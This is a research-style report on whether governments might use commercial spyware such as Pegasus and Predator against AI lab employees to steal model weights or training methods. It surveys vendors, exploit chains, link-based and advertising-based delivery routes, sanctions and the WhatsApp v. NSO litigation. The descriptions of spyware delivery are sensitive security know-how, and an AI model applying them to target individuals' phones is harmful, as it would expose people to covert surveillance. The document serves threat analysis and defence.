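# Mercenary spyware against AI lab employees as a route to model theft

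## What is mercenary spyware, and what is there to steal from an AI lab?

Mercenary spyware is phone-hacking software that a private company develops and sells, mainly to governments, for use against chosen individuals. Once on a phone, it collects messages, calls, photos and locations in the background and sends them to whoever deployed it. Its best-known targets are journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats. Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, could also interest these governments because they work on software that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to create and that a thief could copy.

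### What a spyware vendor sells

Companies that sell mercenary spyware are called spyware vendors, or "commercial surveillance vendors" in Google's reports. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024) documents that many operate openly, with websites, press releases and job advertisements. Vendors sell the means of breaking into a phone together with the spyware itself, the servers that control it, and software for sorting the data it collects. Intellexa, an alliance of vendors that began in Cyprus, makes the spyware Predator. A leaked Intellexa offer covered up to ten phones at a time and included maintenance and training for the customer's staff.

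Predator gives its user access to almost everything on the phone. According to Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator*, an analysis of documents leaked from Intellexa, the company's brochures list emails, stored passwords, contacts, screenshots, photos, control of the microphone, and chats in Signal and WhatsApp. Those apps encrypt messages in transit, but each phone has to display them in readable form, and spyware with full control of the phone can read them there.

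The customer, usually a government agency, is the operator. It picks the target, prepares the message or other lure that delivers the spyware, and watches the results. Vendors strongly emphasise this division of labour. NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the spyware Pegasus, told the European Data Protection Supervisor in 2023 that it does not operate Pegasus and "is not privy to the data collected". Intellexa separated the roles less strictly. In a training video from mid-2023, an instructor connects to a customer's live system, and a control panel lists at least ten customers by code name. Amnesty International does not conclude that Intellexa could reach every customer's system at all times. Still, the video means that material from a target's phone may reach a foreign company as well as the government that ordered the surveillance.

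Ordinary criminal malware makes money by infecting many people. Apple tells its users that mercenary spyware attacks, by contrast, target a very small number of people because of who they are or what they do, cost millions of dollars, and often have a short shelf life. Having so few targets makes the attacks harder to detect. It also means that an operator normally has a reason for choosing a particular person, so a warning to an AI researcher would be worth taking seriously.

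Mercenary spyware differs from a state's own hacking tools mostly in who builds it. Vendors serve governments that may lack the expertise in-house, as CyberScoop noted in its coverage of Google's report, and the tools are good. If governments ever had a monopoly on the most sophisticated capabilities, Google wrote, "that era is certainly over". The two kinds of attacker tend to choose different targets. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, found that state espionage groups concentrated on security appliances and devices at the edge of a company's network, while vendors kept to phones and browsers. So a state with strong hackers of its own has other ways into an AI lab. The spyware market matters more for states without such hackers, because it adds them to the list of possible attackers.

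### The vocabulary of an attack

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, received two text messages with links that promised "new secrets" about torture in the country's prisons. He sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, whose staff opened the link on their own iPhone and watched unknown software install itself. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) identified the software as the spyware Pegasus.

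This was a **one-click** attack, which works only if the target opens a link. Mansoor did not open it, so his phone was not infected. The attack used three **zero-days**, which are software flaws exploited before the maker has released a fix. Apple released its fix about two weeks after the texts. Because the attack used the flaws in sequence, it is called an **exploit chain**. The first flaw let the attacker run code through the web browser, and the other two gave access to the core of the operating system. Attackers need chains because modern phones isolate apps from one another, so that a game, for example, cannot read the owner's messages. A single flaw rarely gets past all of these barriers, and Google says that a chain often includes three or four zero-days.

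A **zero-click** attack needs no action by the target. Santiago Aguirre, who directs the Mexican human rights organisation Centro Prodh, found two texts with malicious links on his phone in 2017, one of them from someone posing as a student of his. He was targeted with Pegasus again in 2022, this time through a zero-click attack with no lure for him to notice. The standard office advice to be careful with strange links would have helped him in 2017, but it would not have helped against the later attack.

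On Christmas Eve 2022, Aguirre and his colleague María Luisa Aguilar Rodríguez learned of the later attack when both received a **threat notification**, a warning from Apple, Google or WhatsApp that a user appears to have been individually targeted. Citizen Lab examined their phones and confirmed the infection. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) stresses that the alert means Apple believes someone tried to compromise the device, and that only a forensic examination can confirm that they succeeded. Apple describes the alerts as high-confidence. It does not name the attacker, and it will not explain what triggers an alert because attackers could use the explanation to avoid detection. An AI lab employee who received a notification would therefore have good evidence of an attempt, but would not yet have evidence of who made it or whether anything was lost.

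### How the trade grew

The mercenary spyware business existed for years before it became well known. The Italian vendor RCS Lab was founded in 1993, and Mansoor was targeted with FinFisher's spyware in 2011 and Hacking Team's in 2012, before he was targeted with Pegasus. NSO Group, founded in 2010, had avoided public attention and had no website. When Citizen Lab published the Mansoor case in August 2016, it knew of no earlier technical analysis of NSO's products, and the report was the first public exposure of Pegasus. The "million dollar" in the report's title refers to the price of such tools. In November 2015, the broker Zerodium had paid $1 million for a similar iPhone exploit chain.

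Google and the security company Lookout uncovered the Android version of Pegasus the following year. By February 2024 Google was tracking around 40 spyware vendors of varying skill, including companies in Italy, Spain, Greece and Israel. It considers the true number impossible to count because new companies open every year and old ones reincorporate under new names. Some have merged or pooled their products, as Intellexa's members did. By 2025, Charrier and colleagues were attributing more zero-days to these vendors than to state espionage groups for the first time.

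Phone makers began to act publicly against spyware vendors in 2021. On 23 November, Apple (2021) sued NSO Group over FORCEDENTRY, an exploit that had installed Pegasus on iPhones without their owners' knowledge. Apple also promised to notify any user it found had been targeted by a state-sponsored spyware attack. It sent the first alerts within a day, and a Polish prosecutor, Ewa Wrzosek, posted screenshots of hers. *Apple Sues NSO Group*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, pointed out that Google had been sending warnings about state-sponsored attacks since 2012 and Twitter since 2015. But Apple's alerts gave investigators a steady supply of phones to examine, and many of the publicly known cases began with an alert.

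Apple has sent these notifications several times a year since then, to users in more than 150 countries. The latest round went to people in 99 countries (Smalley, 2026, *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware*). One recipient, the Turkey bureau chief of the news site Middle East Eye, said it was his third that year. Costin Raiu, a threat researcher who verified several of the notifications, had so far found no signs of compromise in the logs. Because these figures count countries rather than people, they show how widely spyware is used but give little indication of how many phones it reaches.

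Publicity and sanctions have not ended the market for mercenary spyware. Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware, has been through press investigations, a criminal trial in Greece and US financial sanctions. In the summer of 2025, a human rights lawyer in Balochistan, Pakistan, received a WhatsApp link that Amnesty International attributes to Predator. It was the first reported evidence of Predator's use in Pakistan. Later that year, Google warned several hundred accounts that it had identified as likely Predator targets.

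### Model weights

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model performs well, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, calls the weights a lab's "crown jewels". They are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training. RAND also devised a five-step scale for how well a lab protects its weights.

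Stealing a model is economically attractive because models are expensive to train and cheap to run. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) at the time. A thief who had the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture, which is how the weights are arranged, and might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief could use the model immediately, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and could train it further for purposes the developer would refuse to serve.

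Weights are comparatively easy to guard. A lab can keep them on a limited set of secured servers. Most employees who use a model don't need to read the weights file, so the lab can give them an interface that answers questions but doesn't let them copy the weights. The files are also large enough that a security team could notice someone transferring them. Frontier models take up terabytes, and sending a single terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours.

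### Algorithmic insights

The other thing to steal is the knowledge of how to build such a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include the model's design and training recipe, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks that make a finished model faster or cheaper to run. They exclude the weights, the raw data and anything already public.

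An insight such as a training recipe may exist as code on a developer's laptop, in an internal document, on a slide presented to management, and in the memories of the people who worked it out. Some recipes run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes them hard to steal, while others fit into a few sentences. Experts at the study's workshop gave the example of the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on. An idea that compact could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a lab cannot assume that its best ideas will be the long ones that are hard to steal.

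An AI lab's unpublished methods are valuable partly because they save computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A developer that obtained a rival's unpublished methods could get some of these gains sooner.

A stolen insight, though, gives the thief no working model on the day of the theft. It can instead improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights are usable immediately but amount to one model, which newer ones will overtake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before publication would have had no model to deploy, but would have known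 how to make any language model they trained far more usable.

That benefit depends on having the computing power, data and engineers to act on the idea. The study cites the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how far good algorithms can make up for scarce hardware, since its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with roughly a tenth of the compute and budget. The example is somewhat overstated, because DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Insights are worth most to a developer that is already well equipped, and a poorer thief might do better to sell them.

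The two targets overlap somewhat, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The distinction still matters a great deal for an attack that begins with a phone, because a phone is unlikely to hold a weights file of several terabytes, but spyware on it can easily pick up conversations about methods.

### Two questions to keep apart

Threat notifications, forensic examinations and the accounts of the people concerned can establish, at least in part, whether anyone is aiming mercenary spyware at people who work at AI companies. Whether a compromised phone would lead to the model is a separate question. It depends on what a lab's employees discuss and store on their phones, what those phones can open, and what stands between them and the servers that hold the weights.

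Whether spyware has infected a lab employee's phone and whether a single phone could expose the lab's research are separate questions. An operator might infect a researcher's phone because of the researcher's politics or family, with no interest in AI. A lab's research might also be accessible through a single phone even though no operator has tried to steal it. If spyware does reach an employee, the lab could lose a valuable training method without losing its model weights.

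## Who buys spyware, and whom do they aim it at?

Governments are the main buyers of mercenary spyware. In The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), Clement Lecigne, a security engineer at Google, says most of the vendors his team tracks "primarily sell to nation-states". Vendors rarely name those customers, so outsiders have to identify them from the attacks that researchers catch, and occasionally from a court case or a change of government.

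### What the zero-day counts show about supply

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, a fairly ordinary number compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google could tie 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. The Record reports that spyware vendors definitely or likely used 18 of these and state espionage groups 15. Criminals seeking money used the other nine. This was the first time spyware vendors accounted for more of the attributed zero-days than state espionage groups did.

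The lead of three is fragile. Both totals include some attributions that Google considers likely rather than definite, so a few errors could reverse the order. The 48 zero-days that Google could not attribute to anyone could easily reverse it too. State totals also vary widely from year to year. For example, Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025.

Counting flaws rather than attacks probably also overstates the vendors' activity relative to that of state groups. If each attack on a phone requires a chain of three or four flaws, 18 zero-days might amount to only five or six complete attacks, while a state group may need just one flaw to enter a poorly defended network appliance. Charrier and colleagues cite longer chains as one reason mobile zero-days rose from 9 to 15 in a year. Another is that researchers recovered more complete chains, where in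 the past they had sometimes found only one of the flaws.

Google can count only the zero-days that someone has found and disclosed. State groups favour edge devices such as routers and firewalls, most of which cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops. Google found 14 zero-days in such devices and thinks the true number is higher. Vendors have become more careful about hiding their work, which lowers their count too. It is hard to know which group is undercounted more, so the ranking is weak evidence of which one uses more zero-days. It is more certain that vendors now supply zero-day attacks on roughly the same scale as the state groups that Google can see, and to more customers than ever before.

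### How the tools reach other hands

A government can obtain a spyware vendor's tools without being its customer. In February 2025, Google captured part of an iPhone exploit chain that a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using on carefully selected targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the same toolkit through two later users. By the summer, a group that Google suspects of spying for Russia had hidden it on hacked Ukrainian websites, including online shops and sites for industrial equipment, where it attacked selected iPhone users from one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance websites, which attacked iPhone users from any country and searched their phones for cryptocurrency wallets.

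The criminals carelessly left a test version online, which gave Google the whole kit and the name its developers had apparently used, Coruna. The kit contained 23 exploits in five complete chains and covered iPhone software released between September 2019 and December 2023. The phone security company iVerify called the attacks the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones (The Hacker News, 2026).

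Coruna was already old when it spread. In January 2024, Apple fixed the first flaw that Google identified, more than a year before Google caught anyone using it. The kit does not work on current iPhone software, so its later users were looking for people who had not updated their phones. It would have posed little risk to an AI lab that enforces updates.

DarkSword, a second iPhone exploit chain, is more worrying because several of the flaws it exploited were zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes at least four separate uses since November 2025. One group attacked people in Saudi Arabia through a website that imitated Snapchat. One customer of the Turkish vendor PARS Defense used the chain in Turkey, and another used it in Malaysia. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna switched to DarkSword for new attacks through Ukrainian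 websites. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all of them by the release of iOS 26.3.

DarkSword may have reached these groups through a seller, or a chain of resellers, who supplied copies of different ages. The group behind the fake Snapchat site deployed an update that failed to account for a version of iOS already two months old, and Google infers that someone had written the code months before the group obtained or used it. The suspected Russian group was active later than the others, yet its version covered fewer phones. This explanation of how DarkSword spread is an inference from the code, and nobody has published a record of a sale.

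### Trenchant, and the executive who sold exploits

Coruna probably originated in the United States. Two former employees of the US defence contractor L3Harris say that its hacking division, Trenchant, developed at least part of the kit (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*). Both knew the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to discuss their work. L3Harris did not respond to a request for comment.

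Evidence in the code also suggests an American origin. Google noted that the developers had documented their exploits in native English. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes a co-founder of iVerify, who told WIRED that Coruna "bears the hallmarks" of modules that others have publicly attributed to the US government. An American origin seems "likely", the word in TechCrunch's headline. The Schneier post calls it definite based on TechCrunch's story, but that goes a little too far, since the two employees are unnamed and similar code can have more than one explanation.

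A criminal case has established that exploits did leave Trenchant. Peter Williams, an Australian who was a general manager there, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's February 2026 press release, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. His employer had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. His written contracts with the broker also promised him further payments for technical support. Prosecutors valued the sales at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and Williams admitted that they cost his employer $35 million.

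CyberScoop reports that prosecutors said Williams had used his access at his employer, Trenchant. It also reports that details read aloud at the plea hearing pointed to Operation Zero, a Russian company that openly advertises for zero-days, as the broker. The press release names neither company. The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero on the day of the sentencing.

Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that how the kit leaked remains unclear, and Google does not know either. One possible route is through Williams, a manager at Trenchant who sold exploits to a Russian broker, because a suspected Russian group was later found with the kit, which Trenchant reportedly helped to build. But Williams admitted to selling components, and the Department of Justice does not mention Coruna. The sale would also not explain how a surveillance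 vendor's customer had the kit first or how criminals in China got it afterwards.

Trenchant's whole business depended on keeping a small number of valuable files secret, yet Williams, a senior insider, was able to take them out of the company for three years. An AI lab faces the same kind of risk from its own staff, even if none of their phones are infected with spyware.

### Who chooses the targets

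Vendors insist that their customers decide whom to watch, and the clearest recent evidence for this comes from Poland, where the government that replaced the Law and Justice party has been investigating its predecessors' use of Pegasus. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reports justice minister Waldemar Żurek's account from December 2026. According to Żurek, former national prosecutor Bogdan Święczkowski requested Pegasus surveillance of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and politician who had turned from an ally of the then-ruling party into a critic. Święczkowski allegedly demanded the recordings and then received weekly reports, including material protected by lawyer-client privilege.

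If that account is right, a named official chose a named person as a target for what look like political reasons, and the vendor had no part in the choice. Żurek's word alone is not enough to confirm it, because he belongs to a government whose leader says he was spied on. That same week, prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus, so some of the evidence should eventually reach a court.

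Tusk alleged that the vendor, NSO, "had full access" to what the Polish services collected. NSO did not respond to reporters' questions about this. When WhatsApp argued in court in 2024 that NSO operates Pegasus itself, NSO repeated its usual denial. Elina Castillo Jiménez of Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show a role between those two accounts. In her reading, NSO runs the servers that deliver the spyware and relay its data, and monitors customers' systems.

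These disputes conflate three questions that an AI lab would want to separate: who chooses the target, who runs the infrastructure, and who can read the data collected. The evidence against NSO bears on the second question and perhaps the third. The court in the WhatsApp case, for instance, found that an NSO installation server had sent messages through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019. None of the evidence suggests that NSO chooses targets for itself, so the motive that matters to a lab is the customer's. A vendor with remote access could still obtain a researcher's messages, whatever the customer's motive, and Amnesty's earlier findings on Intellexa make that a realistic worry.

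Firmer proof of who ordered the surveillance is scarce. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes European victims who have spent years in litigation and received few answers because governments treat their surveillance as a matter of national security. Poland is unusual because a new government had the files and a reason to open them.

### Which people they choose

Most people who have learned they were targets are involved in politics or in holding officials to account. In Serbia, The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the country's student protest movement, in 2026. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) notes that his was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that Citizen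 Lab had confirmed by forensic examination. Apple sent a threat notification to Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, called the wave of surveillance the largest the country had seen.

Đokić runs a university, but nothing in the case suggests that anyone wanted its research. His public support for the protests is enough to explain the targeting. An AI lab could easily mistake a similar case among its own researchers for industrial espionage.

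Journalists are another large group of targets. In January 2025, WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that it believed Paragon, the Israeli maker of Graphite spyware, had targeted them. WhatsApp said these users included journalists and members of civil society.

Customers also go after the people around a target. In the Polish case, Żurek named two members of Tusk's family, Małgorzata Tusk and Katarzyna Tusk-Cudna, alongside the deputy prime minister, Radosław Sikorski. A relative's phone can pick up the target's side of a conversation, and the relative may have had no security training. An AI company can give its staff hardened phones, but it has no authority over their partners' or parents' phones.

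Few of the targets in these cases are business people. That may be because governments seldom use spyware for commercial ends, but it may equally be because of whose phones get examined. Citizen Lab, Amnesty International and the SHARE Foundation mostly help activists and journalists, who often want to publicize what happened to them. An engineer who received a warning from Apple would probably take the phone to their employer's security team, and the employer would have good commercial reasons to say nothing. The lack of public corporate cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

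Now that spyware tools circulate second-hand, people whose phones are infected were not necessarily singled out. Attackers used the Ukrainian websites to target visitors by location and type of phone, and the fake finance sites to target visitors whose iPhones held something worth stealing. A thief could infect a lab employee's phone with spyware-grade software in the same way, without knowing where the employee worked. The lab would still have to treat the phone as compromised, but the infection would not be a sign that anyone was after its models.

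### Do the states that want AI secrets buy spyware?

Public accusations of stealing American AI technology centre on China, which has little need for spyware vendors. Charrier and colleagues attributed at least ten zero-days to China-linked espionage groups in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 and more than to any other state's groups. In one campaign using the BRICKSTORM malware, China-linked hackers sought technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code and internal development documents. Google suspects they wanted the material to find new flaws in the companies' products, but the campaign still shows Chinese state hackers using their own tools to pursue a technology company's secrets through its network. The only Coruna users Google places in China are the criminals, whom it describes as financially motivated.

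Even a state with skilled hackers may have a use for the spyware market. The group that Google suspects of working for Russia adopted two iPhone kits within about half a year, and Google had first seen other groups using both. Vendors specialise in phones, and a capable state may find it cheaper to acquire their tools than to develop its own. By the same logic, a Chinese group that wanted to get into a researcher's iPhone could also turn to the market. That is a guess about what would be rational, however, and the Russian group used its kits on Ukrainians during a war, which is very different from stealing AI research.

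The United Arab Emirates comes closest to combining an interest in spyware with an interest in AI. The Record lists it among the countries where state-backed groups used zero-days in 2025. Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights defender, was targeted with three vendors' products between 2011 and 2016, which strongly suggests that his government was a customer of all three. The country has also invested heavily in AI. It therefore has the means and a conceivable motive, but none of this is evidence that it has aimed spyware at anyone who works on AI.

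For most other countries in these cases, the connection is weaker still. The alleged Polish targets were domestic opponents and their families. In Serbia, they were supporters of a protest movement and a prosecutor who had investigated corruption. The DarkSword campaigns targeted people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Malaysia, which makes local agencies the natural suspects, but a foreign service could have run any of them.

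Being in the United States does little to protect a lab. When the US government sanctioned people connected to Intellexa in 2024, it said one reason was that their spyware had been used against Americans, according to the journalists' consortium ICIJ. A customer willing to hack American officials or policy experts would presumably be willing to hack a lab engineer too.

The states that most obviously want AI secrets depend least on spyware vendors, and the customers whose targets have become public mostly wanted to watch their critics. The claim that governments will use mercenary spyware to steal AI research is therefore an inference from ability and interest, though a reasonable one. A government that already pays for Pegasus or Predator needs only a researcher's phone number to target them, and what researchers know has become much more valuable since most of these governments became customers.

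### Trade restrictions and sanctions

The United States has tried to restrict spyware vendors by cutting them off from American business. It has blacklisted NSO as a national security risk, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). The listing, made in November 2021, limits what American companies may sell to NSO. It does not forbid other governments to buy Pegasus, and the Serbian infection shows that Pegasus was still in use more than four years later. The listing also did not stop US investors from buying NSO. The company has confirmed the purchase and appointed a former US envoy to Israel as its executive chairman, CyberScoop reports.

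Financial sanctions go further, since they bar Americans from dealing with anyone on the list and make most banks wary of them. The US Treasury used them against Intellexa twice in 2024. In March it sanctioned five companies along with Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, whom it called the "architect" of the spyware, and Sara Hamou, a specialist in setting up offshore companies. In September it added five more people and the Aliada Group, a British Virgin Islands company that had allegedly enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions.

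Charrier and colleagues wrote that Intellexa was still delivering "extremely capable spyware to high paying customers" in late 2025 and had adapted its operations. The new target in Pakistan also dates from this period. Sanctions clearly did not stop Intellexa from selling spyware. They may have raised its costs or scared off some buyers, but outsiders cannot tell without its accounts.

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Hamou and two of the people it had added in September, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* describes the decision as a reversal of the Biden administration's policy towards the three. The Treasury gave no reason in its announcement, but later told Reuters that the removal was part of "the normal administrative process", according to The Hacker News (2025). In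 February, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Treasury and State secretaries about the removals. They cited "Sanctioned but Still Spying", a Google report published less than four weeks before the sanctions were lifted.

Vendors have probably concluded from this that they can plan for sanctions as a business risk, because a company may be able to outlast them and the next administration may lift them.

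### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

The most successful legal action against a vendor so far has come from a company, WhatsApp. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the history. In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices, and WhatsApp sued that October. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton, of the federal court for Northern California, ruled that NSO had broken the federal computer fraud law, its Californian counterpart and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensatory damages and $167.3 million in punitive damages.

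In October 2025, Judge Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to nine times the compensatory damages, or about $4 million. That left NSO owing roughly $4.4 million in total, which is less than 3% of the jury's figure and a little over $3,000 for each of the 1,400 devices. Apple says this kind of attack costs millions of dollars to develop, so a penalty of that size is more like an operating expense than a deterrent.

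The injunction Hamilton issued at the same time has more force. It permanently bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts and from developing, using or selling any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, directly or through a third party. NSO must also destroy its code that depends on WhatsApp. The company asked the court to suspend the order during its appeal, arguing that the damage would be "catastrophic" and possibly fatal to the business. The Record's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp* reports that Hamilton refused.

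NSO's alarm suggests that WhatsApp was an important way onto people's phones. But the order protects only WhatsApp, leaving NSO free to look for flaws in the iPhone's software, a web browser or a competing messenger. It also does not bind other vendors. Pegasus reached Đokić's phone after the injunction took effect, though it is unknown whether it got there through WhatsApp.

NSO has appealed against the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The institute, a free-speech group, filed a brief in May 2026 about the threat that spyware poses to the press, and NSO filed its reply in August. NSO also argues that if the appeals court reverses any part of the judgment, the separate award of legal fees should be vacated too, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

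WhatsApp has found the injunction hard to enforce. In June 2026 it told the court that NSO was breaking the order and asked the court to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp said it had disrupted new attempts to trick users into opening malicious links, and it attributed 23 new WhatsApp accounts to NSO. The evidence was a statement from one investigator, Andrew Blaich, who works on threat intelligence at WhatsApp's owner, Meta. Blaich wrote that the accounts matched technical and behavioural patterns that Meta had earlier linked to NSO's testing. He did not describe the patterns, because WhatsApp feared that spyware companies would learn how to avoid them.

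On 16 October, Judge Hamilton denied WhatsApp's request to hold NSO in contempt for violating the injunction. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) quotes her view that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" when it limited the detail in its evidence. Contempt requires clear and convincing proof, and an expert's conclusion without the reasoning behind it did not meet that standard. Hamilton ruled only that WhatsApp had failed to prove a violation, and did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

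Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Hamilton's position is also easy to defend, since a court that punished a company on evidence it could not examine would be taking the accuser's word. Apple had already dropped its own suit against NSO in September 2024 because continuing might have exposed "vital security information". An AI lab that caught a vendor's spyware on an employee's phone and wanted to sue would probably face the same choice between winning in court and keeping its detection methods secret.

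## How is a phone infected, and how long can it be watched?

A government that has bought mercenary spyware still has to get it onto a particular phone. Google divides the process into five steps: the customer delivers the attack, the attack exploits the device, the spyware is installed, it collects data, and it sends the data back until something removes it. The Intellexa leak is the fullest public account of how one vendor handles these steps. Inside Story, Haaretz and WAV Research Collective investigated the leaked internal documents, sales material and training videos and reported on them in December 2025. Amnesty International, their technical partner, compared the files with its own forensic evidence and judged them genuine. Because some of the files are advertising and the most detailed technical document dates from 2020, they are better evidence of what Intellexa built and offered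 than of what each customer uses today.

### Getting the target to open a link

An exploit chain works only on certain phones and software versions, so a customer needs to know what kind of phone the target carries as well as how to contact them. According to Google, Senpai Technologies, a member of the Intellexa alliance, searched open sources for targets' phone numbers and device types.

Predator relies almost exclusively on one-click attacks, in which the target opens a link to a page that attacks the phone's browser. Amnesty points out that each link is a risk for the operator, because a suspicious target may hand it to investigators, as Ahmed Mansoor did in 2016. Intellexa's links work only once, which makes the attack harder to study afterwards.

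Operators can message a target for days before sending a malicious link. Amnesty International's *Journalism under attack* (2026) describes an attack on Teixeira Cândido, an Angolan journalist who led the country's journalists' union at the time. On 29 April 2024, a stranger with an Angolan phone number began writing to him on WhatsApp, claiming to represent a group of students interested in the country's development. The stranger sent no link until 3 May, when one arrived that supposedly led to a news site the students wanted to show him as a prototype. He seems to have opened it the next day. AI researchers get many polite messages from students, so a similar approach would not look unusual to them.

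### Routes that avoid the click

Intellexa designed several "delivery vectors" for targets who ignore links. These make the target's phone load the malicious page without a tap. Some work only at close range, through the phone's radio or Wi-Fi or through physical access to the phone. Others work remotely, over the internet or the mobile network.

Two of the remote systems, Mars and Jupiter, insert the link into the target's web traffic while the target is browsing. The customer switches the system on and waits for the target to visit a suitable site. Both systems need the cooperation of the target's mobile operator or internet provider, which carries the traffic. They have also become harder to use because most websites now encrypt their connections, which prevents this kind of tampering. Jupiter gets around the encryption only for domestic sites whose security certificates the customer holds.

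Google found a cruder form of help from a mobile operator in 2021, in attacks on people in Italy and Kazakhstan that used spyware from the Italian vendor RCS Lab. Google believes the attackers got the operator to cut off the target's data connection. They then sent a text message offering an app that would supposedly restore it, and the app carried the spyware.

A third remote system, Aladdin, uses malicious advertisements. The customer arranges for one to appear on the target's phone, in an app or on an ordinary news site. According to Intellexa's documents, viewing the ad is enough to infect the device. Amnesty believes that live Predator systems supported Aladdin in 2024. Recorded Future's *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web* identifies two advertising companies that may be connected to it.

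One-time links sent through encrypted messaging apps were still the main way of delivering Intellexa's attacks, but Google has also seen a few Intellexa customers use malicious advertisements to identify targets and redirect them to Intellexa's servers (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator*, 2025). Google also identified the companies Intellexa had created to enter the advertising market, and advertising platforms then closed those companies' accounts.

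Amnesty does not name anyone whose phone was infected through an advertisement, so it is hard to tell how well Aladdin works. Amnesty expects vendors to use such routes more, because targets have become wary of links and true zero-click attacks are getting more expensive.

### Reaching someone in another country

Much of what the leak describes is impractical against someone who works at a lab in San Francisco, because they live outside the territory of almost every known spyware customer. A government can often compel a mobile operator in its own country to alter a subscriber's traffic or hand over their details, but a foreign government has no such power over an operator in California. Mars and Jupiter are therefore mainly tools for domestic surveillance.

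Aladdin is harder to use against a target abroad, although it infects phones through advertisements and Amnesty writes that it could do so anywhere in the world. The leaked documents describe a system that picks out the target by their public IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. The customer can request that number from a mobile operator if the target is in the customer's own country, but would otherwise have to learn it some other way. Some advertising networks accept other identifiers, so a customer without the IP address may still be able to reach the target.

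Travel can remove the obstacle, because an employee who visits family in their home country and puts a local SIM card in their phone becomes a domestic subscriber during the visit.

Attacks sent as messages cross borders most easily, because the customer needs no help from whoever runs the target's network. The limits on their reach are mostly commercial. One leaked Intellexa offer charged €8 million for a basic package, which covered only phones in the customer's own country with that country's SIM cards. Adding SIM cards from five other countries cost another €1.2 million, or 15%. A government already paying for domestic surveillance could probably afford the surcharge.

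At least one version of Predator will not run on an iPhone with US or Israeli regional settings, according to an analysis of a sample in *Predator's kill switch* (Yuan and Avraham, 2026). Yuan and Avraham suspect that Intellexa wanted to avoid legal trouble in those countries. SecurityWeek's *Predator Spyware Turns Failed Attacks Into Intelligence for Future Exploits* suggests that Intellexa excluded phones with US settings because of US sanctions and fear of scrutiny by American agencies.

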